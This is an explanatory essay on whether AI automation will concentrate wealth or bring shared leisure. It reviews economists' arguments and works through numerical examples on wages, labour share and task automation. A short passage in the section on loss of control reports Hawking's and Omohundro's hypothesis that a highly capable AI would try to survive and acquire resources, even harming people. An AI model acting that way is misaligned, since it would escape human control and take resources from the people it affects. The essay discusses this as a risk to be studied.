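# Automation, wealth and leisure: will AI enrich a few or free everyone from work?

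## The two outcomes and the argument behind them

Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, lets a society produce more with the same amount of human work. It does not determine who receives the extra output. Many people consider this uncertainty the main social danger of artificial intelligence (AI), ahead of anything the machines themselves might do, and they usually describe two possible outcomes. Either a small class of owners becomes very rich while most people lack enough work and income, or everyone shares a life of leisure.

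The physicist Stephen Hawking expressed this view in October 2015, when he answered a question from a user of the website Reddit about technological unemployment, which arises when machines take over work faster than people find new work to do. Users had sent in their questions that July, according to the session's archive record, Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2023). His answer appears in the World Economic Forum's summary of the session, *Stephen Hawking*. He wrote that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome will depend on how things are distributed. Everyone can live in "luxurious leisure" if people share the wealth that machines produce, or most people can end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobby successfully against redistribution. Hawking thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

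Hawking's version of this two-outcome framing is conditional. He described what could happen if machines produced everything, without predicting that they would, and the poverty he described comes from a political defeat. By December 2016 he was gloomier. GeekWire quoted him as writing that internet platforms already let very small groups make enormous profits "while employing very few people", a development he called inevitable.

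### Earlier and current versions

The British economist John Maynard Keynes described the leisure outcome in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected technological unemployment to be a passing phase. Within a hundred years, barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930, and a fifteen-hour week would satisfy their need to work. He worried a good deal about how people would fill their days but hardly asked who would own the machines. His forecast was for "all of us, on the average", and that average could rise eightfold even if most people gained nothing.

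Another British economist, James Meade, lectured on that gap in Stockholm. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) complained that discussions of automation asked what people would do with their leisure once an hour or two of work a day was enough. He thought the harder question was what people would do if an hour of work produced a great deal and nearly all of it went to a few property owners.

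Meade took his model from Mauritius, then a sugar-growing island with a fast-growing population, where rich estate owners held the big factories and most of the best land. When labour is that plentiful, one more worker adds little to output. Efficient hiring ties the wage to this small addition, the marginal product of labour, even if output per head is high. Wages then make up a small part of income, and the owners receive the rest. Meade argued that automation could have the same result in a rich country if it raised output per head much faster than it raised the contribution of an extra worker. He thought this was possible but did not claim it was certain. The country would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", where a few people would run the automated industries and the others would compete for work as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids to the very rich. Meade called this the "Brave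 New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous.

He also described the opposite case, in which the economy is just as automated but property is owned equally. Each citizen would get a large part of their income from property, so work would become more a matter of choice. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well. Acting, painting, writing and sport would flourish, because people could afford to do them for others of equal standing.

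Recent versions keep the contrast but replace the automatic factory with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, creating huge profits and massive unemployment and leaving "a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blamed the capitalist system. Ma (2026) reports these remarks in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. Later that autumn, Hinton said he believed that technology companies' investments in AI could pay off only by replacing human labour (Fortune, 2025). However, he expected health care to be an exception, since patients would absorb almost any amount of extra care, and he said in the *Financial Times* interview that people who say what is going to happen are "just being silly".

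Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, described a best and a worst case in a speech on July 14, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). In the worst case, AI displaces workers and a few AI firms dominate the market, so returns go mainly to their owners. In the best case, AI becomes a cheap commodity, people with little training gain skills that once took years to learn, and new kinds of job appear. Barr declined to say which was more likely and added that there could be "many scenarios in between". He saw little evidence so far of job displacement across the whole economy, but some evidence that young workers in certain occupations were finding it harder to get a first job.

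The economist Branko Milanovic, who studies inequality, expects something closer to the bad outcome, but in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* he divides society into four classes. At the top are perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people. Below them are people with both high salaries and high income from capital, a group he puts at about 3 percent of the US population today. Next is a large class of service workers on low to moderate wages, under constant threat of replacement. At the bottom is a "surplus population" with no work, which the state keeps quiet with lifelong benefits and cheap entertainment. *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanovic and Gilman, 2026), an essay that grew out of this sketch, adds that for forty years the same people have held the best jobs and received most of the income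 from capital, and that this period is ending.

These writers agree about concentration at the top but disagree about what happens to everyone else. Hinton foresees mass unemployment. Meade assumed that governments would maintain full employment, so in his scenario poverty comes from low wages. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, side with Meade. Their high-inequality future has a small skilled elite and a large underclass of badly paid service workers, but they say explicitly that it does not involve mass unemployment. The bad outcome therefore has at least two forms, mass unemployment and badly paid work, and a government would need different policies for each.

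### The basic terms

Income is what a person receives in a year, and wealth is what they own, minus debts, at one moment. A young doctor may have a high income but no wealth because of student loans. Wealth produces income, and owners who reinvest that income end up with more wealth. Wealth is also distributed more unequally than income. In the figures Barr gave, the top fifth of US households earned 52 percent of income in 2024, while the top tenth alone held 59 percent of wealth.

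Capital means everything productive that people can own, such as machines, buildings, software and chips. The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest is the capital share. The two overlap because, as Meade pointed out, a considerable part of what educated people earn is a return on the money and time spent on their education. He still counted this return as earnings, as is done in most statistics.

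The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For incomes, it equals the average gap between all pairs of people divided by twice the average income. If a society has two groups and everyone within each group has the same income, the coefficient equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population.

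Automation differs from augmentation, in which a machine makes a person more productive at a task the person still does. Barr's example is the spreadsheet, which took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and made accountants more productive. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Joseph Stiglitz prefers the term "IA", for intelligence assisting, and compares it to the microscope and the telescope. One tool can both automate and augment work. Barr expects AI that writes code to replace people whose only job was basic coding, while helping expert programmers and letting many untrained people build working programs.

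Barr noted that workers whose jobs AI does not affect are lucky if AI mostly replaces labour, but fall behind if it mostly augments labour.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order, but it can be reconstructed as follows.

1. Machines will do much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Total output will be large enough to give everyone a good living.
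3. Markets will pay the owners of machines more and workers less.
4. A small part of the population owns most of the machines.
5. Whether people then share the output is a political choice, and it can go either way.

According to this argument, the central risk of AI is that the technology works as its makers intend but the gains go to only a few people.

Hawking began by assuming that machines would produce enough. Milanovic more carefully distinguishes technology that increases total output from technology that only shifts work from people to machines. He gives the example of dictating his essay to a computer, which saved him some time but did not lead him to produce more essays. If AI mostly shifted work in this way, it would still displace workers but create no new abundance to share. Equal division would then give everyone roughly today's average income, and the leisure outcome would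 be out of reach whatever voters decided.

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) argues that AI will raise capital's share of income. AI increases the amount of capital used per worker, and he does not believe the rate of profit will fall far enough to cancel that increase. It might even stay the same or rise. His conclusion depends on the size of these changes, and his earlier sketch allowed that investment in AI could grow faster than the profits from it. There is also evidence that AI can help weaker workers most. Barr described an experiment in which college-educated professionals took 40 percent less time to write short reports when they used AI, and the quality rose by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI improved most. The experiment measured productivity, however, and employers decide how much of the gain reaches wages.

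The premises about markets and ownership depend on each other. Milanovic and Meade both observed that a shift of income from workers to owners would do little harm in a country where everyone owned a similar amount of capital. Concentrated ownership also matters less when most income comes from work. In Meade's Britain, the richest 5 percent of people held 75 percent of property in 1960, but labour received about 85 percent of personal income, which kept total incomes much more equal than wealth.

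Few of these writers think the two outcomes are equally likely. Brynjolfsson and Unger regard the worse futures as the default, which a country can avoid only through deliberate policy. Some also doubt that sharing money would be enough. Hinton said that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "won't deal with human dignity". Milanovic thinks a large group with an income and nothing to do would be politically explosive. Leisure in the full sense is free time that a person chooses and can afford, and a benefit payment would at most make it affordable.

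### A village of one hundred people

An imaginary village of 100 people shows how the premises fit together. It produces 100 units of goods a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Everyone earns the same wage, 0.6 units. Ten villagers own 90 percent of the capital, and the other ninety own the rest. Each of the ninety receives about 0.64 units, 0.6 from work and about 0.04 from capital. Each of the ten receives 4.2 units, 0.6 from work and 3.6 from capital.

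Automation now triples output to 300 units and cuts the labour share to 10 percent. Total wages fall from 60 units to 30, or 0.3 per person. Capital earns 270 units, and the ten owners take 243 of them. Each of the other ninety villagers gets 0.3 from work and 0.3 from property, a total of 0.60. Each owner gets 24.6. The village is three times as rich as before, but nine villagers in ten are slightly poorer. Equal sharing would have given everyone 3 units.

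| Case | Output | Labour share | Each of the ninety | Each owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 0.64 | 4.2 | 0.32 |
| After automation | 300 | 10% | 0.60 | 24.6 | 0.72 |
| After automation, milder fall in labour share | 300 | 45% | 1.53 | 16.2 | 0.44 |
| After automation, equal sharing | 300 | any | 3.00 | 3.0 | 0 |

Meade's formula for the top group's share of total income is *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*, where *q* is the labour share, *p* is the group's share of all property income, and *l* is its share of all earnings. For the village owners, *p* is 0.9 and *l* is 0.1, so their share rises from 42 to 82 percent as *q* falls from 0.6 to 0.1. For the richest 5 percent in Britain in 1959, Meade estimated *p* at 66 percent and *l* at 17 percent. A fall in the labour share from 85 to 75 percent would have raised that group's share of total income from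 24 to 29 percent. Each one-point fall in the labour share adds *p* − *l* points to the top group's share, which is about half a point in Meade's Britain and 0.8 in the village. If property were spread no more unequally than earnings, the shift from labour to capital would not change the top group's share.

The village's numbers are extreme, and the result depends on them. With output at 300, the ninety lose only if the labour share drops below about 12 percent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the US economy up to 2030. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent while growth reaches 15 percent a year, a pace that would triple output in about eight years. If the labour share in the village were 45 percent, each of the ninety would more than double their income, to 1.53 units, but inequality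 would still rise sharply because each owner would get 16.2. This fits neither of Hawking's two outcomes, since most people would gain a good deal and still fall far behind the owners.

Sharing is a matter of degree as well. In the harsh case, the owners would have to give up only 4 of their 246 units to leave the ninety as well off as they were before automation. Full equality, at 3 units each, would require them to give up 216. A political system might well accept the small transfer but not the large one. Equal ownership of capital would achieve the same equality without any transfer, since everyone would have 0.3 units from work and 2.7 from property. Meade favored moving in this direction.

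The example also assumes everyone keeps a job at half the old wage, which is Meade's version of the bad outcome. Suppose instead the wage stays at 0.6 and half the villagers lose their jobs. Total wages are again 30 units, but among the ninety, those who still work have 0.90, more than before automation, and those without work have 0.30. This is closer to what Hinton fears, and it splits the ninety into winners and losers who may not vote the same way.

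One reader of Milanovic's sketch asked who would buy mass-produced goods if the rich had all the money. Meade's scenario contains an answer, because production follows spending. An economy with a few very rich buyers would produce less for the mass market and more of what those buyers want, including personal service. This would badly hurt firms that sell to ordinary households, but it would not force the owners to share their wealth.

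Even if all five premises are true, they show only that distribution would be a grave problem. Showing that it is the central problem requires comparing it with technical risk, the danger that a technology does not do what its makers or users intend, including loss of human control over AI. Hawking did not rank distribution first. In the same Reddit session, he said that "the real risk with AI" was competence, meaning that a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals that do not match human ones.

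## Is the main risk about distribution or about the technology?

Hawking warned in a single session about two separate dangers, unequal sharing of the gains and machines with the wrong goals. Distributional risk is the danger that a technology works as intended but its gains go to few people. Technical risk is the danger that the technology does not work as intended, and it ranges from an ordinary software error to loss of human control over AI.

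### An obedient machine and a disobedient one

Suppose the village of 100 people has an AI that can do every job and follows instructions perfectly, and one villager owns it. The owner doesn't need the other 99 people's work, so they live on whatever the owner chooses to give them. A generous owner might give everyone plenty, but could stop at any time. Better engineering would not make the 99 any more secure, because the AI already works as intended and would follow selfish orders too.

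Now suppose that each villager owns one percent of the AI and has an equal vote on its instructions, but the AI does not do what they want. They ask for a bigger harvest, and it diverts the whole river to the fields, including their drinking water. If they cannot stop it, all 100 suffer equally. The Gini coefficient stays at 0, and no tax or transfer would help.

Real cases can be harder to classify, because makers, users and the people affected may want different things. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) illustrate the effects of aggressive monitoring with reports of warehouse workers who skip bathroom breaks to keep their jobs. The monitoring software does what the employer wants, so the harm is not a technical failure. It is closer to a distributional one because, the economists argue, tight surveillance also lets firms share less of their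 profit with workers.

Each risk can therefore occur without the other. To say that the danger lies in distribution "rather than" in the technology is to rank one risk above the other, and that ranking needs its own argument. The risks can be ranked by likelihood, timing, damage or reversibility, and the order can differ depending on the measure.

The best argument for treating distribution as the main risk is that machines that work only moderately well can do the harm, without any breakthrough. Many people think the harm has already begun. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on a US Senate committee published a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. According to the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the report opens by complaining that workers have become much more productive without receiving the benefits. Unlike the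 jobs forecast, that complaint can already be tested against data.

### Loss of control

Hawking worried that an AI people couldn't control might harm them without malice. He compared it to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He also cited AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI, whatever its goal, will probably try to survive and acquire more resources, because both improve its chances of reaching that goal. This would harm the people whose resources it took.

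A share in a machine is a legal claim on what the machine produces. If nobody can direct the machine, its shares are worthless, however evenly people hold them.

This shows that control is necessary for shared leisure, but the village with one owner shows that people also need a secure claim on the output. Showing that both are necessary does not show which matters more. Those who put control first can reply that people may never regain control of a machine more capable than themselves, whereas voters can change an unfair tax system at the next election.

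However, an unfair distribution could become permanent too. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that people who live on redistribution in a fully automated economy could do little to stop the owners from ending it. He fears an equilibrium in which those without power have no way to improve their situation.

If both failures can be permanent, which one is the main risk depends on how severe and how likely each is. Loss of control is probably worse, because it could ruin the owners along with everyone else, but its likelihood is disputed. Hawking said in 2015 that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, so he wanted safety research to start early. He thought the critical point would come when AI became better than people at designing AI and could improve itself without their help.

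Some researchers who expect AI to have much more ordinary effects accept a similar condition. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from a machine learning conference in Seoul, defends treating AI as a normal technology unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to expect a discontinuity. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that outperform people at most paid work, was close. AI has advanced quickly since then, so their doubt is now a weaker reason to treat loss of control as the secondary risk.

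Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger more seriously. In an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and fears they are creatures. The comparison conveys how little people understand AI systems, but it is not evidence about how likely those systems are to escape control.

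### Whether AI replaces or assists workers

Other economists object that both priorities treat the technology as fixed. They argue that developers' design choices determine much of how the gains are distributed.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers and median pay of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. The first guides an untrained person through every step of a repair. Airlines would no longer have to pay for scarce skills, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, which helps mechanics do more difficult work but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Few people do this job yet, so the new workers would displace almost nobody. All three tools work as intended, but they would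 lead to very different wages even before any taxes or redistribution.

The economists conclude from such cases that only technologies that create new tasks for people are certain to benefit workers. A tool that speeds up existing work may lower the price of that work, and a tool that lets beginners do an expert's job helps the beginners but hurts the expert. New tasks have been important in the past. The economists cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

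Brynjolfsson bases his case for augmentation partly on bargaining power. A worker whose knowledge is indispensable can demand good pay and a voice in decisions, and no employer can legally own what is in that worker's head. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, transfer it and combine it with the knowledge of thousands of other workers.

He also argues that augmentation produces more to share. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but with clay pots, horse-drawn carts and bloodletting as medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. The choice between automation and augmentation therefore affects both how much there is to share and who can claim it.

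Brynjolfsson thinks the US tax system discourages companies from choosing augmentation, even if it is so valuable. He compares two businesses that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first also pays payroll tax, and its employees pay income tax. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

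Acemoglu and colleagues add a motive for automation that would exist even with neutral taxes. Workers whose knowledge a firm depends on often earn more than they could elsewhere, so managers can raise profits by making them replaceable. Suppose a firm produces 100 units of value, of which 60 go to its workers and 40 to its owners. A new machine cuts the total to 95 but weakens the workers' bargaining position so much that they accept 45. The owners now get 50 and will want the machine, so the conflict over distribution reduces output. The economists also blame the AI industry's focus on AGI, which directs talent and money toward replacing people.

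In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that this programme rests on a confused definition. He points out that expertise earns high pay because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it also makes it less valuable. By the same reasoning, universal schooling would not clearly count as good for workers, since it took away the advantage of the few who could already read. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict tools' effects well enough to know which tools to promote. For example, an AI assistant for teachers might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let many more people teach.

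*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested. It criticises Brynjolfsson for obscuring the possibility of democratic control over technology, and returns the argument to distribution by proposing to question the economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation.

There is some evidence that well-designed tools help workers. In 2024, developers at a Chinese delivery platform added a feature that converts between text and speech for couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had received worse reviews, partly because they struggled to phone customers. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the feature closed the gap in reviews. They also describe an assistant for electrical engineers that reportedly halved the time needed for maintenance reports, but they have no data on its effect on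 wages.

One of their comparisons weakens their case for emphasizing design. They guess that an app that coaches cleaners with disabilities is technically much like the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and they attribute the difference between the two to intention. If they are right, steering research toward helpful tools is not enough, because whoever controls the workplace can use those tools for surveillance.

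Steering is also useful only while people can still contribute something that machines cannot. Governments therefore have a reason to act early, because after full automation they can only redistribute. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, likewise argues that governments can act before they know whether AI will eliminate jobs, slowly change them, create new ones or do all three.

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson agree about augmentation but not about how much AI will raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu's models give much lower estimates and that the two were still looking for common ground. If the low estimates are right, there may be no great abundance to distribute.

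### Slow growth and too few jobs

The economic historian Aaron Benanav accepts in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019) that wages are stagnant and that there are too few jobs for the people who need them. He blames slow economic growth rather than automation.

His argument uses the accounting identity that an industry's employment growth equals its output growth minus its growth in productivity, or output per unit of labour. French manufacturing output grew by 5.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and productivity by 5.2 percent, so employment grew by 0.7 percent. By the early 2000s, productivity growth had slowed to 2.7 percent, whereas a wave of automation should have raised it. Employment still shrank by about 1.7 percent a year because output growth had fallen further, to 0.9 percent. If output had kept growing at its old rate, employment would have risen by more than 3 percent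 a year.

Benanav attributes the slowdown to overcapacity. After the Second World War, one country after another built factories to supply the same world markets. Prices fell, then profits, investment and growth. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but by only 1.6 percent between the 2008 crisis and 2014, and no other sector replaced it as a major source of growth. Benanav expects the result to be mass underemployment more than mass unemployment. He also notes that German and Japanese firms use about 60 percent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than US firms. Yet in 2017 manufacturing employed 17 percent of workers in Germany and 15 percent in Japan, compared with 8 percent in the United States.

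The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused the slowdown. Productivity also influences output, because cheaper goods attract more buyers. Benanav himself observes that this is why manufacturing jobs grew fastest where innovation was fastest until the 1960s. His account therefore depends on the evidence for overcapacity, which comes mainly from factories and ends before modern AI. He could still write that self-driving cars needed human help, but by February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues were describing driverless taxis spreading across US cities. Benanav did acknowledge that a real breakthrough could come at any time.

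The US figures for 2026 are inconclusive on whether productivity growth has accelerated. Bloomberg Businessweek, in a text reproduced in Bennett School's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026), wrote that labour productivity had accelerated noticeably in recent years. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that by many measures productivity growth had barely changed, although the economy was expanding strongly and adding few jobs. By Benanav's identity, strong growth with few new jobs means output per worker is rising, so some of these measurements must be misleading. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests another explanation for the apparent gains: firms were shedding workers they had kept on the payroll in 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover.

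Newer forecasts on this side also disagree about AI itself. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, expects AI's net effect on productivity to be disappointing and the investment boom to end. Nicholas Beuret, drawing on Benanav, warns in Jacobin's *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation* (2026) that AI's success could itself bring stagnation.

The economists Jones and Tonetti model a future between stagnation and abundance. Automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher by 2060. The gains are small because production needs many different tasks, and the ones people still do, which the economists call weak links, limit output however good the machines become. Jones and Tonetti based their numbers on historical evidence, so the model could underestimate the gains if AI takes over tasks faster than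 earlier machines did.

Slow growth would postpone universal leisure, but it would not make distribution less important. Benanav wants to guarantee everyone the necessities of life and thinks a society can do this without full automation.

### How each risk can make the other worse

Concentrated ownership can weaken the checks on unsafe AI. An owner with enough political influence to defeat a tax may also be able to defeat a safety law. Concentration can remove checks inside companies as well, if Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power. Engineers whom a company cannot replace can refuse to release a system they consider dangerous, but the company can ignore them once AI can do their work. But a company without rivals is under less pressure to hurry and could test its systems for longer, so concentration does not always make AI less safe. It does make the public more dependent on one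 company's judgement. In February 2026, Tegmark urged lawmakers to put safeguards into law so that the public would not have to rely on rules that a company sets for itself.

But laws can also entrench the largest companies. Suppose a safety testing rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Small developers would close or sell themselves to large ones, which could then charge higher prices. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, which would leave their systems unchecked, or pay for the testing with public money.

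Even successful safety research could increase distributional risk. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace a worker, but can make mistakes and still be useful as an assistant. AI's current errors therefore protect some jobs, because employers need people to catch them. When a driverless taxi becomes reliable enough to run without human supervision, the technical risk falls, but the taxi company also stops paying someone to supervise it.

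## When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

When a taxi company stops paying someone to supervise its cars, that person loses a job. Rides also become cheaper, and passengers spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for other people. Automation can therefore raise or lower overall wages, so the argument's third premise, that markets will pay owners more and workers less, holds only under some conditions.

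### What happens when a machine takes over a task

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo analyse production as a collection of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters figures and explains them to clients, and a machine may be able to enter the figures but not explain them.

Suppose making a chair takes ten one-hour tasks. Workers earn $20 an hour, so a chair costs $200. A machine then takes over two of the tasks, and each chair needs only eight hours of labour. This loss of work is the displacement effect. If the machine does each task for $2, the cost of a chair falls to $164. Customers buy more chairs or spend what they save elsewhere, and either way the demand for labour rises. This is the productivity effect. The factory can keep all its workers if it sells 25 percent more chairs, which is quite possible after an 18 percent fall in price.

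Now suppose the machine costs $19 per task. The factory still saves a little by using it, but the price of a chair falls only 1 percent, to $198, so hardly anyone buys an extra one. In this case, which economists call "so-so" automation, workers lose the same two hours per chair as before and customers gain almost nothing.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) derives this result in a formal model. Wages and employment fall if machines save employers little money, but both can rise if the savings are large. Mediocre machines therefore threaten wages more than excellent ones do, as long as people have other tasks to move to. Improving a machine that already does a task also helps workers in this model, because it displaces nobody. If the factory replaces its $19 machine with the $2 one, costs fall and no more work is lost.

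Workers also gain when firms create new tasks that people do better than machines. The furniture maker might start fitting chairs to each customer's body, and someone would have to take the measurements. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and argue that it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share. Using industry data, they attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. On this account, the mix of technologies hurt workers because it displaced too much labour for the productivity it added.

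### Why a falling labour share does not mean a falling wage

Wages also depend on how much capital a country has and how easily that capital can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2 percent more capital per worker, compared with 0.5 percent more if it is 0.5. As capital accumulates, its share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

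Economists often study this with a formula in which the elasticity is constant, known as the CES production function:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The weight a is roughly the share of tasks that capital does. In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product, which is (1 − a)·(Y/L)^(1/σ).

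In an economy with one unit of capital, one unit of labour and a capital weight of 0.4, output is 1, the wage is 0.60 and the labour share is 60 percent. If capital grows tenfold while labour stays the same and the elasticity of substitution is 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.4 × 3.16 + 0.6)², or about 3.48. The labour share falls to 32 percent, yet the wage rises to 1.12. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same growth in capital raises output to only 1.56, but the labour share rises to 94 percent and the wage to 1.46.

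| Capital | Capital's weight | Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | any | 1.00 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.48 | 32% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 94% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.7 | any | 1.00 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | 6.32 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.70 | 81% | 2.19 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, investors would probably never build ten times as much capital. The yearly return on each unit would fall from 0.40 to about 0.01, because the extra machines would have too few workers to operate them. With an elasticity of 2, the return would fall only to 0.24, so investors would have more reason to keep building.

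If capital is again one unit but its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.7, as happens when machines take over tasks from people, the wage halves from 0.60 to 0.30. Output does not change in this pure case of so-so automation, because capital is no more plentiful than labour and the economy gains nothing by using it for more tasks.

The labour share can thus fall while wages rise. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it falls only if the share shrinks by a larger factor than output per worker grows. When capital grew tenfold with an elasticity of 2, the labour share fell by almost half but output more than tripled, so workers earned nearly twice as much as before.

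### When more automation raises average wages

The last two rows of the table show what happens if machines take over more tasks when capital is already plentiful. With an elasticity of 2, the wage falls from 1.12 to 0.75. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises from 1.46 to 2.19 even though the labour share drops from 94 to 81 percent. In the second case, workers were the bottleneck, so giving some of their tasks to idle machines raised output enough to make up for labour's smaller share.

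Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general version of this result. They assume a competitive economy in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The labour share that gives workers the highest wage then depends only on capital per unit of labour. If the actual share is higher than this wage-maximising share, automation that reduces it will raise the average wage.

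The economists estimate that the labour share is too high in this sense in all twelve rich countries they studied. They calculate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share in the United States, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which they think held wages back a little.

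These estimates are much less secure than the theorem, because they depend on the units of measurement. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the labour share that maximises wages is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour of work. If a country has $200 of capital for every hour worked in a year, the formula gives a share of about 19 percent, so almost any automation would raise wages. But if the same capital is recorded as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is negative, and any fall in the labour share would lower wages. Autor and Kausik's formula for other elasticities contains the same logarithm.

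A change of units cannot change what workers earn. Measuring capital in dollars introduces a hidden assumption, roughly that one dollar's worth of capital can replace one hour of work a year in a newly automated task. At that rate, a $2,000 machine could replace a full-time worker. This may be true of some AI software, but it was hardly true of most machines between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that their result concerns the average wage, so some workers could lose while the average rises. The result assumes that the labour share falls because of innovation or capital accumulation. If the labour share falls because firms have more market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, with no gain in output to offset the loss. They expect inequality to increase even where automation raises wages.

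The elasticity is uncertain. Autor and Kausik cite studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5, and they estimate 0.92 for the United States. All of these figures come from economies where machines could do only some of the work. The more tasks AI can do, the more easily capital can replace labour, so past estimates may be a poor guide.

### Korinek and Suh's race between machines and capital

In the limiting case, machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs for each. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. The tasks are complements, so more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

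In this model, wages rise and then fall as machines become able to do more tasks. With equal amounts of capital and labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage starts at 1, peaks at about 1.46 when machines can do 29 percent of tasks, and falls back to 1 at 50 percent. From that point, the tasks that only people can do are too few to keep everyone busy, so some people compete with machines and earn only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

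Wages can fall late and suddenly. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity is only 0.2. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time about 83 percent of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for a long time and have no warning of the fall.

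Investment can delay the fall in wages, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. When machines can do half of all tasks, labour stays scarce as long as there is more than one unit of capital for each unit of labour. That threshold rises to nine units when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and to 99 units when they can do 99 percent. Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment can delay the fall.

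Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and wages and output rise together indefinitely, by about 2 percent a year according to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The second and third scenarios reach full automation after 20 years and 5 years, the two ends of the range Hinton gave in May 2023. In both, growth becomes up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large part of all work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first and recover once enough capital has accumulated.

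In the basic version of the model, a collapse returns wages to what workers would earn without automation. That would be a disaster for people used to modern wages, but their pay would not fall to zero.

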